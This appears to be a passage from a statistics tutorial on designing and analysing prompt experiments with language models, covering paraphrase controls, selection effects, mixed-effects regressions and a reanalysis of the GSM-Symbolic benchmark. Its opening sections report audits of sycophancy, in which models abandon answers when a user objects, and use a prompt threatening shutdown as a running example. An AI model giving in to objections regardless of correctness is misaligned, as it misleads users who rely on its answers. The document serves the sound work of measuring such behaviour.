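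| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early, with an answer named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

SycEval's comparison of mild objections measures the combined effect of an objection's timing and whether it names an answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the combined effect is +31.4 points, which makes early objections look more persuasive, but they are less persuasive when both versions name an answer.

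Part of the naming effect is built into the measure, because a model can match the user's favored answer only by coincidence when the prompt doesn't name it. Even in the corrected comparison, the late objection says "I think you are wrong" and the early one doesn't. Gupta and colleagues also tested different models than SycEval did, and SycEval's published figures include stronger objections that name an answer in both versions. The audit therefore doesn't show how much of the original 5-point gap came from naming.

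The threat in the running example has the same fault. Threatening that the operators will shut the model down if its answer is wrong also implies that someone will check the answer. A researcher could add a third prompt that mentions only the checking. Comparing this prompt with the threat isolates the effect of the shutdown, and comparing it with the baseline isolates the effect of the checking.

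Even the position of a sentence can change the result. Gupta and colleagues moved SycEval's instruction to answer concisely from the objection to the original question, without changing its wording. The rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in to the objection fell by 5.1 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B's rate barely changed.

### Would any rewording have done the same?

Rewording alone can change a model's answers, so researchers should compare the effect of any edit with that of a harmless paraphrase. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed why in *Compared to What?*, using 919 medical exam questions from the MedQA benchmark in which the patient's gender was irrelevant. When they swapped the patient's gender, a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions.

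The answers that changed after the gender swap may not show gender bias, because the model also changed its answer on 14.1% of the questions when the researchers instead paraphrased one sentence, altering about the same share of the text. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038), so gender itself may have had a small effect on that model.

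The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under study. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues gave a model 100 patient descriptions and asked whether each patient could manage at home. Paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. A threat adds a sentence to the prompt, so a natural control is a neutral sentence of the same length.

Running the unchanged prompt twice isn't a sufficient control, because it measures only the variation due to luck. In the running example of questions with success probabilities of 90% and 30%, two identical runs would disagree on about 30% of the questions. Rewording the prompt adds more variation. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of an edit, a medical question and a model. In 14 of them, the edit changed answers more than rerunning the prompt did, but in 12 of those 14, it did not change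 answers significantly more than a paraphrase did.

A result like that doesn't prove the edit has no effect. The medical samples were small, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of a patient's description, which makes it too demanding a control.

The share of answers that change is also different from the change in accuracy. If a paraphrase turns 7% of the answers from right to wrong and another 7% from wrong to right, 14% of the answers have changed but accuracy hasn't. A study of accuracy should therefore compare the model's accuracy under the threat with its accuracy under the neutral sentence.

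An effect with a consistent direction can be real even if it changes few answers. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether 4,472 short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by nearly 40% on average, a shift too consistent to be plausibly explained by chance.

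### One threat may not represent all threats

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied market research in which models play shoppers. Each simulated shopper read a customer's message about wanting a product and said whether it would be interested in buying one. The researchers wrote 50 versions of a message about sneakers and compared one half with the other. Both halves described the same product, so a valid test should have found a significant difference only about 5% of the time. In some setups, two standard paired tests found one more than 80% of the time.

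These tests treat each shopper as independent evidence. But a wording that puts off one simulated shopper tends to put off the others too. Adding shoppers therefore measures the difference between the two sets of wordings more precisely without averaging it away. (The formal model in the paper gives both messages the same wording effects, which would cancel in a paired test. The problem arises when those effects differ, as they can in the sneaker test.)

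In an accuracy experiment, the questions correspond to the shoppers, and adding more questions can't make up for testing only one threat. Exam answers may depend less on wording than answers about shopping do. But with enough questions, even the 1.4-point spread between Messing's four prompt wordings would be statistically significant in a paired test.

Helm and Priebe suggest averaging over all the shoppers for each wording, then applying the sign-flip test to those averages. The number of wordings then limits the evidence, and five per message are too few for a significant result. For nearly every model they tried, asking 20 wordings five times each detected a real preference more often than asking five wordings 20 times each. A sample of threats should likewise be large, with as many neutral sentences for comparison. A regression can also treat the wordings as a random sample.

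### Keeping only the questions the baseline got right

A researcher testing whether a threat makes a model abandon correct answers may keep only the questions it got right with the baseline prompt, since it can't abandon a correct answer it never gave. But some of those answers were correct by luck, and the model won't get all of them right on a second run. Accuracy on these questions therefore falls even if the threat has no effect, which is an example of regression to the mean.

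These are the average results when a model answers the same 100 questions twice with the same prompt, if it has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 easy questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of 50 hard ones.

| Result of first run | Easy questions | Hard questions | Accuracy on first run | Accuracy on second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 15 | 100% | 75% |
| Wrong | 5 | 35 | 0% | 37.5% |
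| All | 50 | 50 | 60% | 60% |

Of the 60 questions the model got right, it gets an average of 40.5 easy ones and 4.5 hard ones right again, for a total of 45. Someone who kept only those 60 questions would see accuracy fall from 100% to 75% and might blame the prompt. On the other 40, accuracy would rise from 0% to 37.5%. Accuracy on the full set stays at 60%.

The size of the false drop follows from the variances discussed earlier:

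$$\text{false drop} = \frac{\text{average sampling variance}}{\text{baseline accuracy}} = \frac{0.15}{0.60} = 0.25$$

The drop in accuracy disappears if the model always answers a given question the same way. A stricter filter reduces the drop but doesn't eliminate it. If the researcher keeps only questions the model got right five times out of five, accuracy on a sixth run is still only about 90%.

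As with pilot runs, the remedy is to run the baseline again on the questions that passed the filter. If the threat lowers accuracy by 5 points on every question, then without this rerun accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 70%. The new baseline scores 75%, so the comparison gives the correct drop of 5 points.

Even when two prompts are compared on the same questions, the result can depend on how those questions were selected. In the sycophancy audit, Gupta and colleagues compared putting an instruction to answer with a single letter in the question with putting it in the objection. On the 42 questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly, the model gave in to the objection 14.3 percentage points more often when the instruction was in the question. On the 36 of these that Qwen3-4B had also answered correctly, the difference was 19.0 points.

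### When one answer in a pair is missing

If the model refuses a question under one prompt, or gives a reply the grading script can't parse, the researcher may drop the question from both conditions. In the earlier example of a cautious prompt, this removed the difficulty gap but left out the questions the model had refused.

Dropping pairs can also create an effect where there is none. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly under either prompt, but writes longer replies under the new one. Half of the replies that would have ended in a wrong answer now hit the length limit before giving an answer. Out of 100 questions, that leaves 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 unfinished replies. After the researcher drops the unfinished pairs, the new prompt scores 60 out of 80, or 75%, while the old prompt still scores about 60% on the same 80 questions.

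Pairing doesn't prevent this error, because the questions are equally hard and the filter removed only the unlucky runs. Asking again until the model gives a readable reply produces the same 75%.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction to answer concisely, the length limit cut off 21% of Qwen3-4B's replies with the instruction in one position and 38% with it in the other. They counted cut-off replies as not sycophantic, so the imbalance could have produced a false difference. They found no sign that questions with a larger imbalance also showed a larger change in sycophancy. Adjusting for the imbalance changed their estimate of the difference between the two models only from −6.1 to −6.3 points.

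A researcher should decide how to score missing answers before seeing the results, and should report how many occurred under each prompt. Counting missing answers as wrong measures how often a user would get a correct, readable answer. To learn whether the model could have answered correctly, the researcher can raise the length limit for both prompts and rerun the whole experiment.

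## How do random-effects regressions separate the prompt from the question?

A random-effects regression uses the individual answers. It splits the chance of a correct answer into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that depends on the question, and the researcher can add further parts if the experiment needs them. A paired t-test also works well if the model answered every question with both prompts, but it can't use questions answered under only one prompt or account for the many ways of wording a threat.

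### Building the regression term by term

The regression adds the prompt's effect to the question's effect, and adding effects to probabilities can give results outside the range of 0% to 100%. For example, a prompt that raised the success probability by 10 points on every question would take a question at 95% to 105%. The regression therefore uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which have no upper or lower limit. A success probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 90% to 2.20, and 30% to −0.85.

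The simplest version has two terms:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

Here $x$ is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the threat. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of a correct answer under the baseline, and $\beta_1$ is the change due to the threat. The odds ratio is $e^{\beta_1}$. In R, a free statistics program, the formula is `correct ~ prompt`. This version gives every question the same difficulty, so it amounts to an unpaired test.

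A random intercept gives each question *i* its own difficulty:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + u_i + \beta_1 x, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

In the running example, where the model gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 30%, $u_i$ is +1.52 for an easy question and −1.52 for a hard one. The regression doesn't estimate all these values as separate unknowns. It assumes that they follow a bell curve and estimates only the curve's standard deviation, $\sigma_u$. Statisticians call the result a logistic mixed model, because it mixes fixed effects ($\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$) with random ones. With lme4, the usual R package, the command is

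`glmer(correct ~ prompt + (1 | question), family = binomial)`

where `(1 | question)` means "a separate intercept for each question". The data need one row per answer, showing the question, the prompt and whether the answer was correct.

The software fits the regression by trying many combinations of $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\sigma_u$. For each combination, it calculates how probable the recorded answers would be, averaging over all the difficulties a question might have, and it keeps the combination that makes those answers most probable. It can then estimate each question's difficulty. These estimates lie closer to the average than the raw scores do, especially for questions with few answers. This is sensible because a model that got a question right in both of two attempts probably wouldn't get it right every time.

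The last term, a random slope, lets the effect of the threat vary:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + u_i + (\beta_1 + v_i)\,x$$

Here $v_i$ is the difference between the threat's effect on question *i* and its average effect. In the command, `(1 + prompt | question)` replaces `(1 | question)`. The software also estimates how much $v_i$ varies and how it correlates with $u_i$. The correlation would show, for instance, whether the threat does more harm on hard questions.

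A random slope needs several runs per prompt. With one answer per question under each prompt, the data reduce to the four counts in McNemar's table. Once the total is known, only three of these counts can vary, which is just enough to estimate $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\sigma_u$ but not the two more unknowns that a random slope would add.

Leaving out the slope is risky when there are several runs. In the earlier example, a threat raises the success probability by 10 points on half of the 50 questions and lowers it by 10 points on the rest. Without the slope, the analysis assumes the same effect on every question. It would then find a significant average effect in about 9% of such experiments with ten runs per prompt, and in about 35% with a hundred, instead of the intended 5%. More runs make the problem worse because they make the estimate more precise only for these 50 questions.

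### The errors that led to each term

Psychologists who study language developed these methods to correct their own mistakes. In 1973 Herbert Clark described what became known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers comparing how quickly people recognize nouns and verbs, for example, would allow for differences between people but treat the words they had picked as if no others existed. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, summarize Clark's argument that words have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and that an analysis has to account for both. If the chosen verbs happen to be rare, testing more people gives a more precise measurement, but one that still includes the effect of rarity. Likewise, asking a model the same ten questions a thousand times doesn't remove the effect of those questions' idiosyncrasies.

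Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated tests that average over either people or words. In extreme cases, these tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

Clark proposed combining a test on each person's average with a test on each word's average into one cautious statistic. Most researchers instead ran the two tests separately and required both to be significant. Barr and colleagues explain that both tests can be significant even when the treatment has no effect, because differences between words can make the first significant and differences in how people respond to the treatment can make the second significant.

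*Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) replaced the two tests with a single regression that has random effects for people and for words. Most textbooks at the time covered only nested groups, such as pupils within schools. In a language experiment, every person may see every word, so the two groupings cross. Bates developed lme4, which could fit a regression with crossed groupings. In the same journal issue, *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) extended the approach to right-or-wrong answers.

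At the time, many researchers included random intercepts but no random slopes, believing that intercepts were enough. Barr and colleagues showed in simulations that this could produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives when people or words differed in how they responded to the treatment. They advised including every random effect the design allows.

In a prompt experiment, questions take the place of words. If the experiment tests only one model, it has no equivalent of people, so the questions may be the only source of random effects. If several questions share one conversation, Lin recommends a random intercept for the conversation too. Researchers who test several models usually give each one a fixed effect, since they rarely have enough models to draw conclusions about models in general. Lin suggests a minimum of about 20 models for a stable estimate of how much models vary.

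Regressions with only random intercepts are still common in tests of language models. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) used the formula `accuracy ~ model + setting + (1 | test_item)` to compare one-word answers with answers of any length. One-word answers were correct more often (coefficient 1.037, odds ratio 2.8). The formula assumes the answer format has the same effect on every item. If it doesn't, the very small p-value makes the result look more certain to hold for new items than it is.

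### When no question appears under both prompts

Random intercepts can't remove a systematic difference in difficulty between two separate sets of questions. The regression assumes that difficulty is unrelated to the prompt, so it attributes any average difference between the sets to the prompt.

Suppose the questions asked with the threat are harder than those asked with the baseline by $d$ on the log-odds scale. The average log-odds under the threat are then $\beta_0 - d + \beta_1$. An effect of $\beta_1$ with a difficulty gap of $d$ predicts the same answers as an effect of $\beta_1 - d$ with no gap, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The regression estimates the effect as $\beta_1 - d$ because it assumes there is no gap.

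In the earlier example of confounding, 60% of the questions asked with the baseline prompt were easy, compared with 40% of those asked with the threat. With thousands of questions and many runs of each, the regression would give an odds ratio of about 0.54 with a narrow margin of error, even though the threat has no effect.

Random intercepts can correct the margin of error when the researcher assigned questions to prompts at random. With ten questions per prompt and 100 runs of each question, a regression with random intercepts accounts for there being only 20 questions and gives a suitably wide margin. A random slope is meaningless in this design because each question is run under only one prompt, so the data cannot show how its success probability changes between prompts. Barr and colleagues make the same point about words that can only be nouns or only be verbs.

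Adding known features of the questions to the regression, as in `correct ~ prompt + subject + (1 | question)`, removes the part of the gap that those features explain. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were harder for the models it tested than the physics and biology ones. Adjusting for subject would therefore help if one prompt had more chemistry questions than the other. Adjusting for the question writers' difficulty labels would help much less, because those labels are unreliable.

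### When some questions appear under both prompts

Suppose 50 questions appear under both prompts, 50 only under the baseline and 50 only under the threat. The threat has no effect, but the threat-only questions are 12 points harder than the baseline-only ones. The table shows the average false effect in three analyses, with standard errors in brackets, all in percentage points. It uses the variances from the running example and, to simplify the arithmetic, a regression on plain accuracy.

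| Analysis | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between overall accuracies | −6.0 (6.2) | −6.0 (3.5) |
| Random intercepts | −4.6 (6.1) | −1.5 (2.3) |
| Shared questions only | 0 (7.7) | 0 (2.4) |

The random-intercept regression combines a paired comparison within the shared questions and a comparison between the separate sets, giving more weight to the more precise one. The shared questions get 62% of the weight with one run and 88% with ten, because repetition helps the paired comparison far more. As the separate sets get less weight, they also add less bias.

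If the researcher assigned the extra questions at random, the regression is unbiased and slightly more precise than an analysis of the shared questions alone. But with ten runs this advantage is tiny, 2.3 points against 2.4. When the assignment is in doubt, relying on the shared questions is safer. Comparing the two analyses is also useful because a large disagreement suggests that the extra questions differ in difficulty.

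### Giving every question its own fixed effect

A fixed-effects regression also estimates a separate intercept for each question, but it doesn't assume that the intercepts follow a bell curve or are unrelated to the prompt. Questions that appear under only one prompt don't affect the estimated effect of the prompt, because their own intercepts absorb any difference. On plain accuracy, `lm(correct ~ prompt + question)` gives exactly the average paired difference when every question has the same number of runs under each prompt.

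On the log-odds scale, fixed effects greatly exaggerate the prompt's effect when there are few answers per question. In the McNemar example, the new prompt won 28 of the 40 discordant pairs. Each of these questions has one right and one wrong answer, so its best-fitting intercept places the two success probabilities equally far above and below 50%. The probabilities that best fit the 28 to 12 split are 70% with the new prompt and 30% with the old. The estimated odds ratio is therefore (0.7/0.3)/(0.3/0.7) = 5.4, the square of the correct value, 28/12 = 2.3. The error shrinks as the number of runs per question grows.

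Conditional logistic regression avoids this error by removing the intercepts instead of estimating them. Write $o_0$ and $o_1$ for a question's odds of a correct answer with the old and new prompts. If exactly one of the two answers is right, the chance that it came from the new prompt is

$$\frac{o_1}{o_1 + o_0} = \frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1}+1}$$

The second form follows because $o_1$ equals $e^{\beta_1}$ times $o_0$, so the question's difficulty cancels. Setting this chance equal to the observed 28/40 gives an odds ratio of 2.3. With several runs, the method holds fixed the total number of correct answers to each question and uses how they divide between the prompts. The R command is `clogit(correct ~ prompt + strata(question))`, from the `survival` package.

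The four analyses give these odds ratios for the same 200 questions:

| Analysis | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracies (61% and 69%) | 1.4 |
| Random intercepts | 2.3 |
| Conditional logistic regression | 2.3 |
| Ordinary logistic regression with fixed effects | 5.4 |

Random intercepts and conditional logistic regression agree because every question has one answer per prompt. They can differ when some answers are missing, and then the conditional method is the safer choice if question difficulty may be related to the prompt. Its main drawback is that it doesn't estimate how hard the questions are, so the researcher can't convert its odds ratio to percentage points without more information. It also assumes the same odds ratio for every question, so with repeated runs the researcher needs to cluster its standard errors by question if the claim is about other questions too.

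### Why two correct odds ratios can disagree

The table's odds ratios of 1.4 and 2.3 are both correct. The ratio of 1.4 compares the overall odds of a correct answer under the two prompts, while the ratio of 2.3 is the factor by which the odds change on any one question, assuming that factor is the same for every question. The two ratios differ whenever questions vary in difficulty and the prompt has an effect, even with no confounding.

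Suppose a prompt doubles the odds of a correct answer on every question in the running example.

| Questions | Baseline accuracy | Baseline odds | New odds | New accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 9 | 18 | 94.7% | 4.7 points |
| Hard | 30% | 0.43 | 0.86 | 46.2% | 16.2 points |
| All | 60% | 1.5 | 2.38 | 70.4% | 10.4 points |

Although the odds ratio is 2 for every question, the overall odds rise from 1.5 to 2.38, an odds ratio of 1.59. The overall gain in percentage points is the average of the gains on easy and hard questions, but odds ratios don't average this way because odds are a nonlinear function of probability.

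This makes odds ratios hard to compare between studies. If every question had a baseline success probability of 60%, an odds ratio of 2 would raise accuracy to 75%, a gain of 15 points instead of 10.4. The odds ratio of 2.8 for one-word answers would raise accuracy by 24 points on a question with a baseline of 50%, but by only 6 points on one with a baseline of 90%. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports accuracy effects as odds ratios with 95% intervals, from regressions with a random intercept for each test prompt. These aren't directly comparable with odds ratios computed from overall accuracies.

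Researchers should therefore convert their results to percentage points:

1. Use the fitted regression to calculate each question's success probability under the baseline.
2. Calculate it again with the prompt effect added.
3. Average the differences over all the questions.
4. Repeat the whole calculation on bootstrap samples of questions to get a margin of error.

To make a claim about the wider population of questions, the researcher can replace the actual questions with many simulated ones whose difficulties come from the estimated bell curve.

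Doing the calculation only once, for a question of average difficulty ($u_i = 0$), overstates the gain. In the running example, that question has a success probability of 66%, and doubling its odds raises this to 80%. The apparent gain is 13 points instead of 10.4, because the calculation leaves out the easy questions, on which the prompt can improve accuracy only slightly.

Another option is to run the regression on plain accuracy, which gives coefficients directly in percentage points. Messing did this for MMLU and used log-odds as a check. In both versions, differences between questions within a category accounted for over 70% of the variance, but prompt wording accounted for 2.7% on plain accuracy and 6.1% on log-odds.

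### Narrower margins in exchange for assumptions

The NIST report AI 800-3 makes the most prominent case for using these regressions on language models. In it, Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. They compared three ways of estimating how accurate each model would be on all questions like those in GPQA-Diamond. The simple average had the widest margins of error, averaging several runs per question narrowed them, and the regression narrowed them further. All three gave similar accuracies.

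The regression gains precision by making extra assumptions, such as that question difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST says the regression's advantage holds when it is "well specified", meaning its assumptions roughly fit the data. If they don't, the narrower margin of error may be too narrow. The comparison also concerns the accuracy of single models. A paired comparison of two prompts already removes differences in difficulty, so a regression can add less precision there.

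The regression also separates variance between runs from variance between questions. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. They answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each logic question, but their scores varied more between table questions. A prompt experiment on the table questions would therefore gain more from pairing, and one on the logic questions would gain more from repeated runs.

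### Small experiments and Bayesian versions

Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, analyzed a test of only 25 questions about R programming. Three models answered each question three times, and a grader marked the answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct. A regression for ordered grades, with a random intercept per question, gave an odds ratio of 1.73 favoring Claude 4 Sonnet over GPT 4.1, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 3.26. A Bayesian version of the same regression gave a 92.1% probability that Claude was better.

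That probability is easier to understand than a p-value, but it depends on the same assumptions. Neither version has a random slope, so both assume the gap between the models is the same on every question. The analysis had three runs per question, so it could have allowed the gap to vary, which would probably have made the result less certain for other questions.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents Bayesian regressions and software from the UK AI Security Institute, designed partly for tests with fewer than 20 data points. The approach relies mainly on a prior distribution, which describes which effects are plausible before the researcher sees the data, and on partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for related groups, such as two sets of coding questions, towards each other.

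In a small experiment, the prior can strongly affect the answer. In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. The prior gave a low probability to a standard deviation above 0.2 between domains. The 8,025 answers easily outweighed this prior, but with only ten answers per domain, it would have made the two estimates almost equal. A researcher with little data should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results.

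Luettgau and colleagues also suggest judging two models by whether their separate intervals overlap, and calling them equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. This rule is unreliable because two wide intervals can coincide when there are too few data to show a difference. As in any paired comparison, the relevant interval is the one for the difference, which the Bayesian regression provides directly. To claim equivalence, the researcher should check that this interval contains only differences too small to matter.

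Another example from Luettgau and colleagues is closer to a prompt experiment. They varied how much reasoning two models did on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten runs per task. Most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%. An ordinary regression that gives similar tasks the same success rate fits such data poorly, so they propose a beta-binomial regression, in which each task has its own rate and the rates can cluster near 0% and 100%. A bell curve of log-odds can also produce many rates near 0% and 100% if it is wide enough. For example, if the curve is centered on a 50% success rate and has a standard deviation of 4, about 46% of the tasks would have success probabilities below 5% or above 95%.

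### Treating the wording as random too

To support a claim about threats in general, the researcher can write several threats and several neutral sentences and add a random intercept for the wording:

`correct ~ prompt + (1 + prompt | question) + (1 | wording)`

Each wording belongs to only one condition, so wordings have the same limitation as separate sets of questions. The regression can widen the margin of error to allow for chance differences between wordings, but it can't correct for threats that are systematically longer or more confusing than the neutral sentences.

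The 1.4-point spread in accuracy between Messing's four prompt wordings suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. With one wording per condition, the choice of wording adds a standard error of about 1 point to the gap between conditions, or a margin of 2 points either way, however many questions there are. Ten wordings per condition would reduce that standard error to 0.3 points. Accuracy may well vary more between threats, since Messing's wordings all kept the task the same.

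A fifth version of the prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies hit the length limit. Messing excluded it because wordings can count as a random sample only if they differ just in phrasing. Including it and scoring the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to the prompt to 70%.

Whether to treat a factor as fixed or random depends on what the researcher wants to generalize to. Messing treats models and temperature settings as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had several models answer the same yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Its regression treats the questions as fixed and the papers as random, which makes sense if the researchers want to ask those same questions about other papers.

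### When the regression fails to fit

lme4 searches for the best-fitting values step by step, and it gives a convergence warning if the search ends without finding them. It may also report a "singular fit", meaning that it estimated a variance of zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. In a worked example with three people and three words, Baayen and colleagues got a correlation of −1.00 between random intercepts and slopes, although the true values in their invented data had a correlation of −0.71. They took this as a sign that the regression had too many terms for 18 observations.

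The first remedy is to try another search algorithm. If that fails, the researcher has to simplify the model. *Letter and word identification in the fovea and parafovea*, a study of reading, followed a typical order, removing first the correlations between random effects, then the random slopes for interactions, and then the slopes with the smallest variance. In a prompt experiment, removing the correlation means writing `(1 | question) + (0 + prompt | question)`, with the two prompts coded as the numbers −0.5 and 0.5.

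Researchers disagree about when to drop a slope. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* describes two camps, one that includes as many slopes as possible and one that keeps only those that significantly improve the fit. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* warns that including every slope can make real effects harder to detect if the slopes barely vary. But Barr and colleagues say this problem was usually negligible in their simulations, and that small experiments often fail to detect slopes that do vary. For a prompt experiment with repeated runs, including as many slopes as possible is the better default, because there is rarely a good reason to expect a threat to affect every question equally.

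lme4's default approximation can be inaccurate when each question has only two or three answers, even if the fit produces no warnings. With a single random intercept, adding `nAGQ = 25` to the command gives a more exact calculation. If the model gets every question right under one prompt, the best-fitting odds ratio is infinite, and the researcher needs a Bayesian prior or a different method. For Bayesian regressions, Luettgau and colleagues recommend running the search from several starting points and checking a statistic called R-hat, which is close to 1 when the searches agree.

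The researcher can also simulate new answers from the fitted regression and compare them with the real ones. If the simulated data have about 40 questions that the model always gets right and the real data have 90, the bell curve fits the questions' difficulties poorly. *Sensory sharpening and semantic prediction errors unify competing models of predictive processing*, a study of speech comprehension, used the R package DHARMa for this kind of check.

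The simplest check is to compare the regression's effect in percentage points with the average paired difference. With complete data, the two should be close. Kuhn and Couch call Miller's formulas correct but "myopic", because regressions can handle almost any design. But as Lin notes, when every group has the same number of answers, averaging within groups first is equivalent to a multilevel regression. For two prompts, one model and complete data, the paired t-test on question averages already allows the effect to vary between questions, and it can't fail to converge.

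## What changed when the GSM-Symbolic results were reanalysed?

A random intercept cancels out a question's difficulty only if the question is the same in both conditions. In the widely shared GSM-Symbolic experiment, the questions stayed almost the same, and researchers still disagree about how much the changes matter.

GSM8K is a public set of school word problems, and many models have probably seen its questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether models could still solve the problems once the details changed. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to get 5,000 variants. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 88% to 82.1%, though GPT-4o barely changed (95% to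 94.9%).

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models might have seen some of the original questions in training. They also took the drop, and the larger drops on questions with extra clauses, as a sign that current models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

### Same steps, bigger numbers

One template asks how many bouncy balls came in a tube, given the total number of toys and the number of each other kind. The original has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and 62 toys in all, so the answer is 14. In one variant the numbers are 71, 47, 30 and 238, and the answer is 90. Mistral 7B Instruct added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 from 158, and replied that the question must contain an error.

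Both versions of a question need the same steps, so matching them by template cancels most of what makes the problem hard, but not the harder arithmetic in one version. Unlike adding a threat to a prompt, GSM-Symbolic changes the questions themselves, so anything that changed along with the names and numbers, such as the size of the numbers, can confound the result.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, noticed that the bouncy-ball template can't produce the original question it was based on, because it draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. They measured how often two models correctly added numbers of various lengths, and used this to estimate the chance of getting all three sums in the problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the original's and 82.1% with the template's.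 That 4.5-point gap is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

This is one template, and it may not be typical. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B Instruct's solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference lowers accuracy by about 2 points, while the model's reported drop was about 8. Arithmetic errors therefore probably explain some of the drop for this model, but not most of it.

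### One score against fifty

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 variant scores differs from the score on the originals. The test treats the score on the originals as exact. Phi-3.5-mini's 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the drop of 5.9 points gives *t* = 12.

But the originals are also one set of 100 questions. If they were no different from the variants, the score on them would vary as much as the score on any single set of variants. The 5.9-point difference is 1.7 standard deviations of that variation, which isn't significant at the usual threshold.

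Ivanova and colleagues had only the published totals, so they used an unpaired test. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. An unpaired test is too conservative for matched questions, so the count of three probably understates the number of real drops.

Two of those four results also look like errors in the published table. For five models, the table gives the base version and the version further trained to follow instructions identical variant scores, down to the standard deviation. As a result, Gemma 7B seems to fall from 50% to 25.6% and Llama 3 8B seems to rise from 61% to 74.6%. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) ran both models again in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. In the rerun, Gemma 7B went from 48.0% to 47.7%, and Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

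Długosz and colleagues attribute the mismatches between their scores and the original scores mainly to changes in the models' published versions. However, the largest mismatches on the original questions, on the variants and in the drop in accuracy all involve base models with duplicated scores, so a copying mistake seems a likelier explanation for those.

### Eight models out of twenty

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one that wouldn't run on their hardware. For each model, they fitted a logistic mixed-effects regression with a random intercept per template, then refitted it to 2,000 bootstrap samples of whole templates. The regression has no random slope, but resampling whole templates allows for a drop in accuracy that differs between templates.

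Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, and the drop was statistically significant for eight. An initial reanalysis, which fitted each regression once and used a bell curve to calculate the margin of error, had found ten significant drops. After a Holm correction for 20 tests, only the drop for phi-2, an older Microsoft model, was still significant.

The table shows the eight models, with p-values in brackets. Odds ratios below 1 mean that the model did worse on the variants.

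| Model | Drop in points | Odds ratio | Odds ratio adjusted for number size |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
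| Gemma 2B | 7.0 | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
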